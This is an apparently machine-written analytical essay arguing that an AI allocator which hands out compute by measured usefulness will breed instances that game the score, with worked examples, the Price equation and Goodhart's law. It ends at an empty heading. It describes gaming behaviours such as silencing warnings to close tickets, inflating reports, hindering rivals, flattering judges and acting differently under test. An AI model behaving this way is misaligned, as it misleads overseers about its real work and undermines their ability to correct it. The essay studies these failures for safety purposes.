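# How an AI that allocates compute by measured usefulness can breed instances that game the measure

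## The argument and the ideas it rests on

When many AI systems share the same limited hardware, something has to decide which systems run, how many copies of each to run, and how much computing power each copy gets. A single coordinating AI might make all of these decisions, and an obvious rule is to give more to the systems that look most useful. The coordinator then acts as a kind of breeder, because the systems that score well on its measure of usefulness multiply. A habit that raises a system's score without improving its work can therefore spread through the population, even if no system intends to cheat.

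The argument for expecting instances to game the measure combines two older ideas. The first is evolution by selection, which happens wherever things that vary multiply at different rates and pass on their differences. The second is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people base decisions on it.

### A fleet of repair programs

Suppose the hardware has room for 1,000 AI instances that repair software faults. Users report faults by opening tickets, and at the end of each week the coordinator counts the tickets each instance has closed. It keeps the 100 instances with the highest counts, deletes the other 900, and fills the space with nine new copies of each survivor. An ordinary instance fixes 40 faults a week and closes 40 tickets. When a fault is hard to trace, one instance habitually switches off the warning message that led the user to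 complain, then closes the ticket. It fixes only 35 faults a week but closes 50 tickets.

That instance ranks first, so the next week begins with ten instances that have the habit. There are 100 a week later and 1,000 the week after that. The coordinator's count of closed tickets has climbed from about 40,000 a week to 50,000, its highest yet, while the number of faults fixed has dropped from about 40,000 to 35,000.

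The numbers are invented, and the cull is harsher than a sensible coordinator would choose. The example also assumes that copies keep the habit, that no honest instance can match 50 tickets, and that nobody checks the closed tickets for three weeks. The procedure itself is less far-fetched. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a very similar one for brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce the workings of an individual human brain. An owner would train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods and test how well each performed. The owner would then use the best performers as the template for the next "generation" and delete the rest to free their computing power. Shulman also imagined altering the emulation software directly, to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expected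 most alterations to do damage but thought some might raise productivity, and the owner could delete the failures with little loss.

The scheme depends entirely on the test, and Shulman does not discuss what happens if some copies are better at the test than at the work. He proposes checking the copies' loyalties through psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software, but these checks are meant to detect bad motives. They could miss a loyal instance that silences warnings and sincerely "regards" a closed ticket as a job done.

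### The terms

The coordinating AI in its strongest form is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain. The coordinating AI is the *allocator* when it hands out compute and copies.

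A singleton that allocates compute by measured usefulness replaces the market's selection pressure with its own. The argument considers a singleton partly because it looks like a way to escape that pressure. Shulman expected that in an unregulated market even a modestly more productive line of emulations would outbid the others for hardware, and he named a singleton as the one arrangement that might control such evolutionary pressures. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, similarly allowed that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection. Most of the argument would also hold for a company that manages a fleet of AI agents. But the company has competitors and can go bankrupt if its fleet decays, which is a crude check on its measurements that a singleton lacks because it has no rivals.

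An *instance* is one running AI process, together with its weights (the numbers set during training), instructions, memory and context (the material it is currently working from). Two instances with identical weights can therefore differ. A *lineage* is an instance and all copies descended from it. A *heritable difference* is a difference between instances that copying passes on.

*Usefulness* is what an instance contributes to the allocator's real aims. The *score* is what the allocator measures and acts on instead. If both are in the same units, *score inflation* is the score minus the usefulness. In the repair fleet, 50 tickets were closed but only 35 faults were fixed, so the score inflation is 15. *Gaming* is any trait or behavior that raises the score by more than it raises usefulness, whether or not anyone intended it. The warning-silencing habit is gaming because it adds ten to the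 score and takes five from usefulness. A habit of writing reassuring status reports that added six to the score and one to usefulness would also be gaming, even though it would make the instance slightly more useful.

Finally, *fitness* is the rate at which a lineage's share of the population grows or shrinks. It is not a measure of merit, and in the repair fleet the fittest lineage is the worst at repairs.

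### Selection needs three conditions and no motives

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals in a population must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and different variants must multiply at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes or living things, and *The Selfish Machine*, a critical reply to Hendrycks, likewise treats natural selection as a process that can run in any material. The repair fleet meets all three conditions in an extreme form, since its copies are exact and its losing variants disappear within the week.

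Real AI populations would be messier, but the conditions for evolution are easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that successive versions only need to resemble each other, so imitation or the reuse of old training data can replace copying. Variation doesn't need to be random either. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, described evolution as essentially trial and the weeding out of error, and counted deliberate design among the sources of trials. An AI that rewrites its own instructions before the allocator copies it therefore still supplies variation.

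Under natural selection, nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Slow gazelles leave fewer offspring because cheetahs catch them. Under artificial selection, someone does choose, as when a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, applied this distinction to AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments and control erodes, where they expect cheating, parasitism and deception even from very simple systems.

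On this classification, an allocator is a breeder, with a machine in the farmer's place. A breeder can in principle select for whatever it likes, but whether such control would produce docile AI, as it produced docile livestock, is disputed. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. But an allocator can select only on what it can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", a term from biology, where the phenotype is an organism's observable form and behavior, as distinct from its genes. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They can also fail to distinguish a repaired fault from a silenced warning, if both leave the same closed ticket.

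Instances don't need to want anything for this to happen. Miller and Drexler remark that evolutionary game theory, in which success in one round determines how many of each type exist in the next, can work without assumptions about motives or values. They illustrated the process with a simulation modeled on one by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Pairs of simple strategies played 200 moves of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they earn three points each, and if both defect, they earn one each. If only one defects, the defector earns five points and the cooperator earns none.

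A "con man" that always defects therefore earns 1,000 points against a "sucker" that always cooperates. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, earns only 600 against a sucker. In a population full of suckers, the con men multiplied quickly. Once they had thinned out the suckers, they earned few points, and tit for tat, which earns 600 points against its own kind, drove them to extinction. These strategies are a few lines of code with no goals, but the exploitative one still spread while the scoring favored it.

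The con men eventually failed because they took their points from other players and ran short of victims. The repair instances get their points from the allocator, so the hundredth instance to silence warnings gains as much by it as the first, and their gaming need not die out in the same way.

Motives could still make the problem worse, because an instance that understood the scoring and wanted to multiply would probably find ways to game it faster than blind variation would. But screening out every such instance wouldn't solve the problem, because the habit of silencing warnings would still spread if some instance had it and it scored well.

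### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Compute and copies follow the score.
2. The score is an imperfect stand-in for usefulness.
3. Instances differ in ways that copying passes on.
4. Some of these differences raise the score more cheaply than real usefulness does.
5. Correction is too slow or too weak to remove them.

Therefore lineages that game the score gain share of the population.

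Selection comes from the first and third premises. If the allocator gave every instance an equal share regardless of score, instances would gain nothing by gaming the score. Heritability could also fail. Shulman suggested replacing emulations after a short period of work with fresh copies of one saved state, so that their values could not drift. An allocator that did this with its instances would erase any habits they had acquired since the save. It would also erase anything they had learned, which is a drawback if learning on the job is part of what makes them useful.

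The second premise is the easiest to accept, and the problem it describes does little harm by itself. If the allocator's measurements were noisy, so that luck inflated some scores one week and others the next, the allocator would copy the lucky instances, but the copies would not inherit the luck. Selection would be less efficient but would still favor usefulness. The trouble starts when the error comes from a trait of the instance, because its copies inherit that trait and are mismeasured in the same way.

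The argument depends most on premise four. "Cheaply" here means with less effort or computing time, or by a smaller change to the instance. Tracing a difficult fault may take an hour and switching off its warning a few seconds, so an instance with a fixed amount of computing time can score far higher by switching off warnings. If honest work were always the easiest way to a high score, the imperfection in the measure would hardly matter, because selection would not favor instances that exploit it. How often honest work is the easiest way will vary from task to task, and it is hard to see how to settle this in general.

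The fifth premise is that gaming can spread faster than audits catch it. In an *audit*, the allocator checks the usefulness itself of some of the instances, which takes substantial resources, and it can then penalize any inflation it finds. In the repair fleet, the habit took over within three rankings. A monthly audit would have found it in every instance examined, but by then the allocator would have deleted all the honest instances it could have bred from instead. Keeping old copies in storage would avoid the loss of those honest instances.

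The conclusion is about shares of the population. It does not establish whether gaming lineages take over completely or whether total usefulness falls. Usefulness fell in the repair fleet, but only because silencing warnings took the place of real repairs.

### Where the pieces come from

Miller and Drexler contributed the oldest part of the argument. They observed that when evolving programs compete for processor time, parasites can evolve if the programs can assert their own value and so generate claims on resources from nothing. Their example was EURISKO, an early AI program whose rules competed for processing time on a numerical rating of how interesting they were. Shulman added the case of minds that an owner can copy, test and delete at will, and suggested that a singleton might govern their evolution. Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI agents in general, and listed both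 being useful and "only appearing useful" among the traits that could help an AI spread. In his account, the pressure comes from rivalry between companies and between armies, which a singleton would have ended. Müller and colleagues distinguished evolution controlled by a breeder from evolution in an ecosystem, and warned that even the breeder's scheme can go wrong.

Harris (2026) gives the closest formal version of the argument in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He models AI programs that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives but don't control what the programs design. In one case, he makes a program's fitness the sum of two parts, one from genuine usefulness and one from deceiving or manipulating the evaluator. He then proves that the population's average for each part rises to its maximum.

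The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which reproduces itself unchanged from then on. It also assumes that some reachable programs come close to maximum usefulness and maximum deception at once, which Harris notes does not follow from each having a maximum. Usefulness rises in his model because of this last assumption, but it falls in the repair fleet, where usefulness and deception compete for the same hours.

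Harris suggests that basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, could reduce the risk. This would help if the weak point is a human judge who can be charmed or misled. But a count of closed tickets is about as objective as a criterion can be, and the repair fleet gamed it without deceiving any particular person.

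## How an allocator's score becomes fitness

Gaming took over the repair fleet in three weeks partly because the coordinator kept only the top-scoring tenth of its instances and deleted the rest. Gaming spreads more slowly if the allocator deletes no instances outright and gives each one compute in proportion to its score. That rule is also simple enough to calculate the spread exactly.

Crow and Kimura note in *Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations* that a breeder can select on any character he likes. An allocator starts with the same freedom, but under the first premise it ties the number of copies an instance gets to a score. Any heritable trait that affects the score then comes under selection, including traits the allocator never considered.

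### The update rule

Suppose the hardware is fixed and the allocator divides it up afresh each round, as follows:

*next share = present share × score ÷ mean score*

The mean weights each lineage by its share. The score has to be per unit of compute, or a lineage would score higher just by being large.

A lineage with 5% of the compute and a score of 12, in a population with a mean score of 10, gets 5% × 12 ÷ 10, or 6%, in the next round. Its share grows by a factor of 1.2, which is its fitness for that round. If the mean later rises to 12 and the lineage still scores 12, its share stops growing. Lineages that still score 10 shrink, even though they work as well as before.

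Computer scientists know this rule from genetic algorithms, programs that search for good solutions to a problem by copying, altering and discarding candidates. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, call it proportionate reproduction and solve it by first ignoring the limit on population size. If hardware were unlimited and each lineage multiplied by its own score every round, its size after *t* rounds would be its starting size times its score to the power *t*. Dividing each lineage's size by the total gives exactly the shares that the rule produces on fixed hardware. The ratio between any two lineages therefore changes by the same factor every round, the ratio of their scores. The solution agreed well with Goldberg and Deb's simulation of a population of 200 that began with a single copy of a type 1.5 times as good as the rest.

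The limit on hardware therefore doesn't protect the majority from being replaced. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow (1969) describe a fundamental property of natural selection: an advantageous gene can gradually replace others without much effect on total numbers. A combination of genes that was very rare at first can become the prevailing type in a population whose size never changes.

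### Honest and gaming instances

Suppose honest instances have a usefulness of 10 and a score of 10. Gaming instances have a usefulness of 7 and a score of 12, so their score inflation is 5. Gaming instances start at 1% of the population, copies are exact, scores stay fixed, and there are no audits or resets.

In the first round the mean score is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 12 = 10.02, so the gaming share grows from 1% to 1% × 12 ÷ 10.02, or about 1.2%. The ratio of the gaming share to the honest share starts at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies it by 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. Gaming passes half the population once this ratio has grown more than 99-fold. It has grown about 95-fold after 25 rounds and about 114-fold after 26, so gaming passes half in round 26.

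| Rounds completed | Gaming share | Mean score | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.02 | 9.97 |
| 10 | 5.9% | 10.12 | 9.82 |
| 20 | 27.9% | 10.56 | 9.16 |
| 26 | 53.6% | 11.07 | 8.39 |
| 30 | 70.6% | 11.41 | 7.88 |
| 40 | 93.7% | 11.87 | 7.19 |
| 50 | 98.9% | 11.98 | 7.03 |

In the long run, mean usefulness approaches 7, 30% below where it started, while the mean score approaches 12, which the allocator records as a 20% improvement.

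Most of the loss comes in the middle. The first ten rounds lower mean usefulness by less than 2%, which would be easy to miss even for someone who could measure it. The next thirty lower it by more than a quarter. The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but that growth changes the mix of instances most when the two types are about equally common.

Gaming wins here only because it has the highest score. Suppose another 1% of the population were exceptionally able honest instances, with a usefulness and a score of 13. Gaming instances would still displace ordinary ones at first, but their share would peak at just under 12% after about 20 rounds. By round 40 it would be below 4%, and the exceptional instances would make up nearly all the rest. The outcome therefore depends on whether better work can outscore gaming, which is the question behind the fourth premise.

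The arithmetic also leaves out luck. If the allocator draws its copies at random, with chances proportional to score, a lone gaming instance gets 1.2 copies on average but has about a 30% chance of getting none. On a standard approximation, its lineage has roughly a two in three chance of eventually dying out. The lineages of ten such instances, or 1% of a population of 1,000, have only about a 2% chance of all dying out. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, treat this kind of chance variation as an important characteristic of any selection method. Luck probably eliminates many individual gaming mutations, but it helps little if instances keep finding the same trick.

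### The Price equation

Real instances would vary by degree in usefulness and in inflation rather than fall into two types, and some would be high in both. The Price equation covers this more general case.

In *Selection and Covariance* (1970), George Price showed that the change a round of selection makes in a trait's average depends on one quantity, the covariance between the trait and fitness. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when instances above average in one tend to be above average in the other. The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself, and it measures how widely the instances differ.

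If *s* is the score, *z* is any trait, a bar marks a mean and Δ marks the change over one round, then with perfect heredity

*Δz̄ = Cov(s, z) ÷ s̄*

This follows from the update rule. The new mean of the trait is the sum of each lineage's *z* times its new share, which is its old share times *s* ÷ *s̄*. That sum equals the old population's average of *s* × *z*, divided by *s̄*. Subtracting the old mean, *z̄*, leaves the average of *s* × *z* minus *s̄* × *z̄*, all divided by *s̄*. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of *s* and *z*.

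Frank (1995) records in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* that two other geneticists, Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967, had found this short form independently. Price's own advance was to add a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two terms selection and transmission. When offspring are exact copies of their parents, the transmission term is zero.

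The trait *z* can be any quantity, even one nobody has measured. In Price's example from outside genetics, students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course does not change their IQ. The equation then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who pass, even if the examiners never see an IQ score. Similarly, an allocator that assigns compute only by score also changes the average usefulness of its population, and the equation gives the size of that change.

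Write *u* for usefulness and *i* for inflation, so that *s* = *u* + *i*. The covariance of the score with usefulness is then the variance of usefulness plus the covariance of usefulness with inflation, and similarly for inflation:

*Δū = [Var(u) + Cov(u, i)] ÷ s̄*

*Δī = [Var(i) + Cov(u, i)] ÷ s̄*

For the honest and gaming instances at the start, usefulness has a variance of 0.0891 and a covariance with inflation of −0.1485, and the mean score is 10.02. With these values, the equation gives a change in mean usefulness of about −0.006, which matches the result from the update rule.

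Adding the two lines gives the change in the mean score, which equals the variance of the score divided by its mean. A variance can't be negative, so the mean score can't fall as long as copies are exact and scores are fixed. Frank notes that biologists usually call this result Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, though it isn't what Fisher meant. The mean score would also rise if the allocator were breeding only for inflation, so a rising mean is no evidence that the instances are becoming more useful.

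### Three populations

Here is the result of one round of proportional allocation in three populations, each with a mean score of 10.

| Variance of usefulness | Variance of inflation | Covariance | Change in mean usefulness | Change in mean inflation | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.1 | +0.125 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.2 |

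In the first population, instances differ mainly in how good they are at the work. They differ less in how much they inflate their scores, and this inflation is unrelated to ability. Four fifths of the rise in the score comes from better work, and the rest is inflation. This is roughly what the allocator's designer would have hoped for, and few people would give up the gains to be rid of the inflation.

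Instances in the second population vary as much in inflation as those in the first, but they are nearly equal in usefulness. The proportions have reversed, and four fifths of the rise in score is now inflation. A population could easily pass from the first condition to the second. Selection removes the poor workers, and the survivors all approach the limit of what can be done in the time allowed, then differ mainly in how they present their work. An allocator that had judged its score by the early results would have good reason to trust it, but those results would no longer apply.

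This order of events is likely in some settings, but it doesn't follow from the equation. If there were only a few ways to inflate the score and every instance soon had them, the remaining differences would be in usefulness and later gains would be mostly real. As Frank explains, the equation gives the new average but not the new variances and covariance, so by itself it covers only one round. The three rows are separate populations, and deriving one from another would require further assumptions.

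In the third population, usefulness falls. The covariance is negative because the instances that inflate most also tend to do less real work, for example by silencing warnings instead of making repairs. Usefulness falls only if the negative covariance is larger in size than the variance of usefulness, which means that the less useful instances have higher scores on average. With a covariance of −0.5 instead of −1.5, mean usefulness would have risen by 0.05. So a population can slowly become more useful even when gaming is common and interferes somewhat with work.

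Only the covariance enters the equation, so it makes no difference whether instances inflate their scores by design or by accident. Frank makes the same point about cooperation among relatives, writing that natural selection is "indifferent to the cause of the statistical associations".

The allocator can't tell which population it has. It knows the scores, so it can compute their variance, which is 5 in the first population. But the variance would also be 5 if usefulness had a variance of 1, inflation had a variance of 7 and their covariance were −1.5. The mean score would then rise by 0.5 a round, as it does in the first population, but mean usefulness would fall by 0.05. An allocator that compared the second population with the third would prefer the third, because its mean score is rising faster.

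Some biologists have complained that the Price equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing without further assumptions. He responds that a child learning the game needs to know that the team with more goals wins, and that the equation gives a completely general definition of selection.

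Both points seem right for the allocator. The equation can't show that any real population of AI instances has a covariance of −1.5, and someone who doubts the argument can reasonably ask for the measurement. But it does show which measurements would settle the matter. The complaint that "the score is imperfect" is too vague, because the outcome depends on how widely usefulness varies, how widely inflation varies, and how the two are related among the instances being compared.

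The Price equation also applies well beyond explicit breeding. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive a common form for natural selection and most of the algorithms that train neural networks, in which fitness means relative performance. He adds that fitness is no longer the same as relative performance if other forces also act on the shares, which qualifies the first premise. For example, if an allocator guaranteed every lineage a minimum share, its score would still influence which lineages grow, but the simple formula with *s* would overstate how much.

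### How hard the allocator selects

Proportional allocation is a fairly weak form of selection. In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz measures a scheme's strength by its selection intensity, the rise in the mean score over one round divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For proportional allocation, this equals the standard deviation divided by the mean. The first population above has an intensity of 2.24 ÷ 10, or about 0.22.

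If the allocator adds 100 points to every score, perhaps as a credit for being online, the honest instances score 110 and the gaming instances 112. The difference is still 2 points, but the odds of gaming grow by less than 2% a round, so gaming instances take about 255 rounds to reach half the population. Selection also weakens on its own as the population becomes more uniform, because the standard deviation of the scores shrinks. Goldberg and Deb found that this made proportional selection less effective at maintaining steady pressure, unless the designer rescales the scores.

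Many designers would therefore want stronger selection, and the obvious choice is to copy only the few highest-scoring instances. Biologists call this truncation selection, and *Efficiency of truncation selection* (Crow and Kimura, 1979) describes it as the most efficient form of directional selection. The paper adds that blurring the cut-off, so that fitness rises steadily over a range of one or two standard deviations, reduces efficiency but not greatly.

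If the scores follow a bell curve, Cantú-Paz's formula gives an intensity of about 1.75 for an allocator that copies only the top tenth. That is nearly eight times the intensity of proportional allocation in the first population, and the ratio is larger in the other two, where the scores are closer together. The next table shows the changes over one round under each rule, assuming usefulness and inflation jointly follow a bell curve.

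| Population | Proportional: usefulness | Proportional: inflation | Top tenth: usefulness | Top tenth: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances 4 and 1, covariance 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.14 | +0.78 |
| Variances 0.25 and 1, covariance 0 | +0.025 | +0.1 | +0.39 | +1.57 |
| Variances 1 and 4, covariance −1.5 | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.62 | +3.10 |

Under these assumptions, harder selection increases real gain and inflation in the same proportion. That makes it attractive in the first population, where an allocator could achieve in one round the gain that would otherwise take about eight. In the third population, it makes the decline more than twelve times as fast.

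The difference is larger with the two types. Under the repair fleet's rule, gaming instances grow from 1% of the population to 10% after one round and 100% after two. They took 26 rounds to pass 50% under proportional allocation.

The size of the advantage also hardly matters under truncation. If gaming instances scored 10.1 and honest ones 10, proportional allocation would take 462 rounds to bring the gaming instances past half the population, while copying the top tenth would still take only two rounds to make them all of it. In practice, random variation in the scores would obscure such a small difference, and truncation would take longer. But an allocator that ranks its instances ignores how close their scores were, so it can reward a trick that gains almost nothing as much as a breakthrough.

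Goldberg and Deb's formulas show the same contrast across a range of scores. The population starts with one copy each of many types, with scores spread evenly from near zero up to the best, and the formulas give the number of rounds until the best type fills all but one of the places. With 256 types, proportional selection takes about 1,400 rounds. Repeatedly picking two instances at random and copying the better one takes 11 rounds.

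Selection can be strong even when the allocator chooses what to copy at random. Goldberg and Deb analyzed a program called Genitor, which replaces one individual at a time and always deletes the worst. They showed that even if it chose parents at random, the number of copies of the best type would at first grow by a factor of about 2.7 over as many replacements as there are individuals in the population. An operator who deletes the weakest instance as routine housekeeping whenever space runs short would be selecting harder than the proportional allocator in the honest-and-gaming example.

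Cantú-Paz warns, as do Goldberg and Deb, that such speed can cause premature convergence, in which a population becomes uniform before it has found a good solution. A fleet taken over by gaming instances in two rounds is a bad case, because any exceptional honest lineage that might have appeared in round ten would now have to arise from them. Goldberg and Deb list slower growth among the possible remedies. Slower growth leaves more time for better workers to appear and for someone to notice the inflated scores, but it delays real improvements by about as much. It also doesn't change the eventual winner if nothing else intervenes. If honest instances score 10 and gaming instances score 12, any rule that consistently gives more copies to the higher score will eventually fill the fleet with gaming instances.

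## Kinds of gaming and how they relate to Goodhart's law

Gaming instances took over in the worked example because it gave them higher scores than honest ones. Whether they would also score higher in a real fleet depends on how the score departs from usefulness (the second premise) and whether exploiting that gap is easier than doing better work (the fourth).

The idea that a measure fails under pressure comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a later rewording that is now more familiar, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt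 it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law arguably came first. Campbell had in mind people who corrupt the measure, but Goodhart's wording doesn't require them, so it fits a population in which no instance intends to cheat.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "regulator" who can't observe the goal itself. The regulator picks a metric, sets a threshold, and admits only the cases that exceed it. An allocator that copies the top-scoring tenth of its instances does the same thing. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution, where the cases selected in one generation produce the next, as an important example of this selection pressure. They distinguish four ways the metric and the goal can diverge.

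In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. The instance that closed the most tickets this week is probably a good worker that also drew an easy batch. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It suggests correcting for the problem with Bayes' rule, which in practice means discounting high scores in advance. An allocator that knows its scores are half noise can halve every instance's lead over the average. This corrects its forecasts but doesn't change the ranking, so it still chooses the same instances to copy.

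Extremal failures appear only at unusual values of the metric. Between 30 and 45 closed tickets a week, more tickets may well mean more repairs, but an instance that closes 500 is almost certainly doing something else. The designer may have based a simplified metric on too few observations, or the relationship between tickets and repairs may itself change at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

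The causal variant requires the regulator to intervene. Suppose the allocator notices that instances with long repair notes make more repairs, and orders every instance to write long notes. The notes will be longer, but the instances won't necessarily make more repairs. Similarly, someone who uses a model of wind speed to plan a large field of windmills may forget that the windmills slow the wind.

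Finally, in the adversarial variant, another agent manipulates the metric to serve its own goals, as when an instance files one fault as five tickets to get more copies of itself. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant, named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras.

The habit of silencing warnings fits better under what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause than under adversarial failure, because the instance that had it needed no goals of its own. With an ignored additional cause, several things move the metric and only some of them relate to the goal. In this case, a ticket closes whether the fault is repaired or hidden. When a regulator merely selects on such a metric, the result is a regressional or an extremal failure.

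Shortcuts of this kind are hard to rule out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is "unhackable" only if it ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the true goal does. This strongly supports the second premise, since no practical score will meet that condition. It supports the fourth less strongly, because the shortcut it shows to exist may be one that no instance ever finds, or might be harder than honest work.

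### Selection, learning and planning

A fleet can come to silence warnings through selection, learning or planning. In selection, the allocator copies an instance that already happened to silence warnings. In learning, an instance picks up the habit on the job because high scores reinforce it. In planning, an instance works out how the allocator scores instances and decides to silence warnings.

The closed tickets look the same in all three cases, so an observer has to intervene to tell them apart. One test is to announce a new scoring rule without applying it, for example by telling the instances that only faults that stay fixed for a month will count. A planner should change its behavior on hearing this, but an instance that only learns from feedback should carry on until its scores change. The next step is therefore to apply the new rule while suspending all copying and deletion. If the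 habit fades within individual instances, they are learning, but if it persists in each and fades only after copying resumes, selection was maintaining it.

A planner may suspect a test and not change its behavior, which would make it look like an instance that cannot plan. An instance that cannot plan may look like a planner because it inherited a simple tendency to do whatever announcements mention. An immediate change is better evidence of planning than the lack of one is evidence against it. The routes can also combine, as when one instance learns a trick and the allocator then copies that instance. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies a further possibility, that coding agents pass such tricks to one another. In its training setup, a leaky evaluator supplies the rewards and a strict one is used only for auditing, so the difference between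 their pass rates measures how inflated the agents' score is.

Selection works even if the instances have no information about being scored, because the allocator does the comparing. Best-of-n sampling, a common technique, shows this. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question, and a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people prefer, picks the one it rates highest. The model that wrote the answers receives no score and its weights don't change, so if the chosen answers exploit the reward model's mistakes, selection alone must be responsible.

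Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that when best-of-n sampling had enough candidates to choose from, the predicted quality of the chosen answers kept rising while their real quality fell. They found a similar relationship between predicted and real quality in models trained by reinforcement learning, where the model does learn from its scores. Best-of-n picks answers only once, so it doesn't show what many rounds of copying would do, but it does show that this gap can appear without an instance that knows what it is doing.

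### What instances can exploit

It is also useful to sort gaming by the weakness that it exploits, since each weakness calls for a different repair to the score.

| Kind of gaming | Weakness in the scoring | Example in the repair fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating reports | The allocator relies on an instance's own account | Logging a partial fix as a complete one |
| Taking credit for others' work | Only the last contributor earns points | Closing tickets after another instance has traced the fault |
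| Hindering rivals | Compute depends on relative scores | Occupying a test server that other instances need |
| Choosing easily measured tasks | Some useful work earns few points | Taking spelling errors and leaving slow memory leaks |
| Favoring quick results | Scoring comes before the consequences | Applying patches that fail after the weekly ranking |
| Behaving differently when tested | Tests differ recognizably from ordinary work | Making real repairs only on test tickets |
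| Flattering the judge | The judge responds to things other than quality | Writing warm, confident summaries of poor repairs |

Selection can produce all of these kinds of gaming, including those that sound as if they require cunning. Suppose the allocator's test tickets are shorter and tidier than real ones, and some instances happen to work more carefully on short, tidy tickets. Those instances will do well in testing and multiply, so the fleet will behave better under test than at work, even if no instance recognizes a test. Flattery can arise the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If an allocator had used that model, an instance that merely apologized a lot would have gained compute.

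An allocator that watches only the fleet's total score will notice some kinds of gaming more readily than others. Inflated reports raise the total, so they look like progress. Taking credit moves points from one instance to another and leaves the total unchanged, unless the instances that lose credit work less or disappear. Hindering rivals lowers the total. Suppose two lineages each have half the compute and a score of 10, and one hinders the other until its rival scores 8. The mean score falls to 9, and the obstructive lineage, with its own score unchanged, grows from 50% to almost 56% of the fleet in one round.

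### Hard cases for the definition

Hindering rivals is a borderline case of gaming because it may not raise the instance's own score. It still counts if the instance's usefulness includes the damage it does to other instances' work, since its usefulness then falls while its score stays the same.

An honest instance might fix 40 faults in a lucky week and get credit for 50. This isn't gaming, because its copies won't inherit the luck that earned the extra ten. But if the allocator once assigned the instance to an easy queue, and its copies go to the same queue, their scores will stay inflated. The lineage will then spread just as a gaming lineage would, and the allocator will have the same problem, though "gaming" is an unfair word for an instance that did nothing wrong.

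A very useful instance may also advertise itself. Suppose its work is worth 12 and its weekly summary adds another 3 points to its score. Only the summary is gaming, so deleting the instance would be a mistake, particularly if the others are worth 10. The case is less clear if the allocator had undercounted the work at 9 and an accurate summary brought the score up to 12. Under a literal reading of the definition, the summary is still gaming, because it raised the score and produced no repairs. Accurate information does seem useful in itself, since it helps the allocator, but exempting accurate summaries is risky because the habit of writing summaries will spread whether or not they stay accurate.

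Finally, a score can undervalue a specialist. Suppose an instance that finds rare security holes does work worth 15 but scores only 9, while ordinary instances do work worth 10 and score 10. The specialist's inflation is minus 6, the opposite of gaming. Under proportional allocation, the ratio of specialists to ordinary instances falls by a tenth each round, to about a third of its starting value after ten rounds. A score can therefore damage a fleet even if no instance games it, and an allocator that corrected every inflated score would still lose its specialists.

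### Light and heavy tails

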